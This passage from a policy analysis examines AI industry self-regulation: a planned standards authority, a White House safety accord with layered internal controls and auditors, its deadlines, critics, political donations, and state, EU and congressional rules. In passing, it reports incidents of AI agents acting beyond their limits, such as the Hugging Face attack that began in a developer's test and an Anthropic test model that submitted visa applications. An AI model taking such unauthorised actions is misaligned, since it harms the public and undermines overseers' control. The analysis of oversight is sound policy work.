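Membership is another open question. The three founders are among the most capable developers, but a company outside the authority could release a model without waiting for the authority's tests, and would still benefit if the authority improved the public's opinion of AI. However, if the founders made membership necessary for doing business, they could act as a cartel. They might, for example, require tests that they could easily afford but a smaller competitor, such as the Canadian developer Cohere, could not. Strict tests may be justified even if they are expensive, so the founders' rivals and the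 public need a way to check that a requirement reduces danger.

It is also unclear who would test the models. If the authority mainly certifies auditors, it will resemble the oil industry's Center for Offshore Safety more than INPO, which sends its own inspectors. Testers need access to the models, and the Council on Foreign Relations points out that companies currently grant it at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A body with access to every developer's unreleased models would also be an attractive target for spies.

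The tests also have weaknesses. Benchmarks quickly become too easy, and results often come without any estimate of their uncertainty. A certificate can go out of date when a developer changes its model. An AI product may be different after a few months, whereas a nuclear reactor can be much the same when an inspector returns two years later.

To reduce conflicts of interest, the Council on Foreign Relations recommends separating the jobs of defining what counts as safe, building the testing equipment and evaluating the models. AI companies could pay for shared equipment, but none of their money should influence the definition of safety. This would avoid the conflict of interest that API had in offshore oil.

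### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the text, under which each company would have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking other systems.
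2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The accord covers training, so it is better suited to preventing incidents like the Hugging Face attack than a review just before release. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the accord's wording on hacking to incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed.

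Auditors in the third layer assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but each company decides what it intends. A company that designed a weak monitoring system and ran it as planned could pass. The audits of Responsible Care members had a similar limitation and brought no measurable improvement.

Each company will also choose its own auditor. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a technology auditor argues that the accord therefore needs rules for auditors, so that careless auditors cannot undercut careful ones. Auditors have a commercial interest in such rules, but the concern is reasonable because a company that wants an easy audit can hire a lenient auditor.

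The second and fourth layers depend on whether managers listen. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack. An internal team can prevent such a failure only if it has the power to stop a test or can quickly reach someone who does.

### The first deadlines

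The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to several. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, give the details:

| What each company should do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check that its models are safe | End of 2026 |
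| Appoint an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | End of 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to review whether it is complying | End of January 2027 |

These dates make the accord easier to check, since outsiders can see whether a company has named an auditor by January. But the commitments are still voluntary, and the accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone had examined its models.

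The task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force asked the president's science advisers to study the risks, including the control of models and accountability for them.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the force's leaders, Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to report hacks and other incidents to the government. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. No new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company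 that ignored the warning.

Trump has also considered a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but he did not say who might sit on it.

### The case for acting without the government

The companies can argue that they are acting because the government has not. They first wanted a standards body with federal oversight, and Hassabis's plan would eventually have become compulsory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September that his company would slow down, and called for national and international standards. In the accord, the signatories accepted that turning their commitments into law might make sense.

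This record distinguishes the AI companies from API, which spent years resisting a compulsory safety rule. Waiting for Congress would also leave the public less protected. But a company can support regulation in general and still oppose a particular bill, or prefer rules that are hardest on its rivals. Whether it supports a specific law that could penalize it would be better evidence of its intentions.

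Some supporters of limited government like the voluntary approach. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the accord a positive step in many ways but adds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The administration has been more relaxed about the danger than the developers have. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He predicted that people would use frontier models for good, and said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch those who did not. This is close to a rogue-actor account, because he attributes the danger to people who misuse a model. That explanation does not fit the Hugging Face attack, which began in the developer's own test.

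Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". His company sells the chips that developers use to train their models, so it has a strong interest in developers not slowing down. Safety and speed sometimes conflict. OpenAI had to pause some of its training after the attack, for example, though safety research can also make a product more useful. At the same event, Amodei spoke of "very real risks" and said that ways of addressing them were still under discussion.

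### The case against self-policing

Critics object that the companies are setting their own terms. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord as an agreement to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised self-regulation, although Meta created its own Oversight Board.

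Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that reducing the harm requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. He thinks the race drives companies to make unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the public. If he is right, companies' promises to manage their own controls won't solve the main problem, because a developer that stops to fix a fault still risks falling behind.

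Many Americans share some of these doubts. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the accord, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development. These answers do not show which kind of regulation people would choose.

### Political spending

AI companies and their executives also spend heavily on politics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee. AI executives and investors were among its largest individual donors that year. Brockman later signed the White House accord on OpenAI's behalf.

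Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also backed Leading the Future, a group of political committees that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The group favours light national rules over separate state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger AI safeguards.

These donations do not prove that anyone bought the accord, since Trump had other reasons to oppose new rules, including competition with China. But they make it harder to believe that the industry regulates itself only because the government will not act. Some of its members have paid to influence government policy, though they disagree about what that policy should be.

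### How the plans score

The table uses the same rough scale as the earlier comparison of industry bodies. The scores for the planned authority are provisional.

| Feature | FINRA | Planned standards authority | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Strong: fines, suspensions and expulsion | Undecided | Weak: none |
| Outside inspection | Strong: its own examiners, with the SEC above them | Some: would certify auditors | Some: each company hires its own auditor |
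| Disclosure | Strong: publishes penalties and brokers' records | Undecided: incident reports may not be public | Weak: auditors report to the company's board |
| Number of firms | More than 3,000, by law | Three founders | Six |
| Shared liability | Some: brokers help fund protection for a failed firm's customers | Weak: none announced | Weak: none |
| Regulator behind it | Strong: the SEC | Weak: no government oversight planned | Weak: a task force without new legal powers |

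The planned authority resembles FINRA in general form but so far lacks the parts that give FINRA its power. INPO worked without formal fines, but it could rely on shared liability, an insurer and a regulator able to close a plant. AI developers have nothing comparable to any of these. They do share a reputation, and the accord suggests they know it. Huang said the companies were "moving together as one".

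The accord includes more companies than the authority, but Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, and nor did any Chinese developer.

### The laws around them

State law may supply some of the missing pressure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the companies' deadline for hiring auditors. It gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. That penalty is far too small to outweigh a $300 million saving from skipping tests, although a company would also risk bad publicity and lawsuits.

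An Illinois law goes further on inspection by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The accord's audits could prepare companies for this requirement, but companies could also cite them as a reason for other states not to follow Illinois.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers to support an industry body much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission supports INPO, but the American companies have not designed their authority around the European regulator.

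Three proposals in Congress would each create a federal regulator able to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. None has become law, and Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse.

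The White House accord is modest, but most of the leading American developers have signed it. If broad participation matters as much as it did in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, the accord could weaken support for such bills more than the standards authority could.

Courts may act before Congress does. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic warned investors in its share-offering prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If such claims succeed, insurers and investors will have their own reasons to ask what a company's auditors found.
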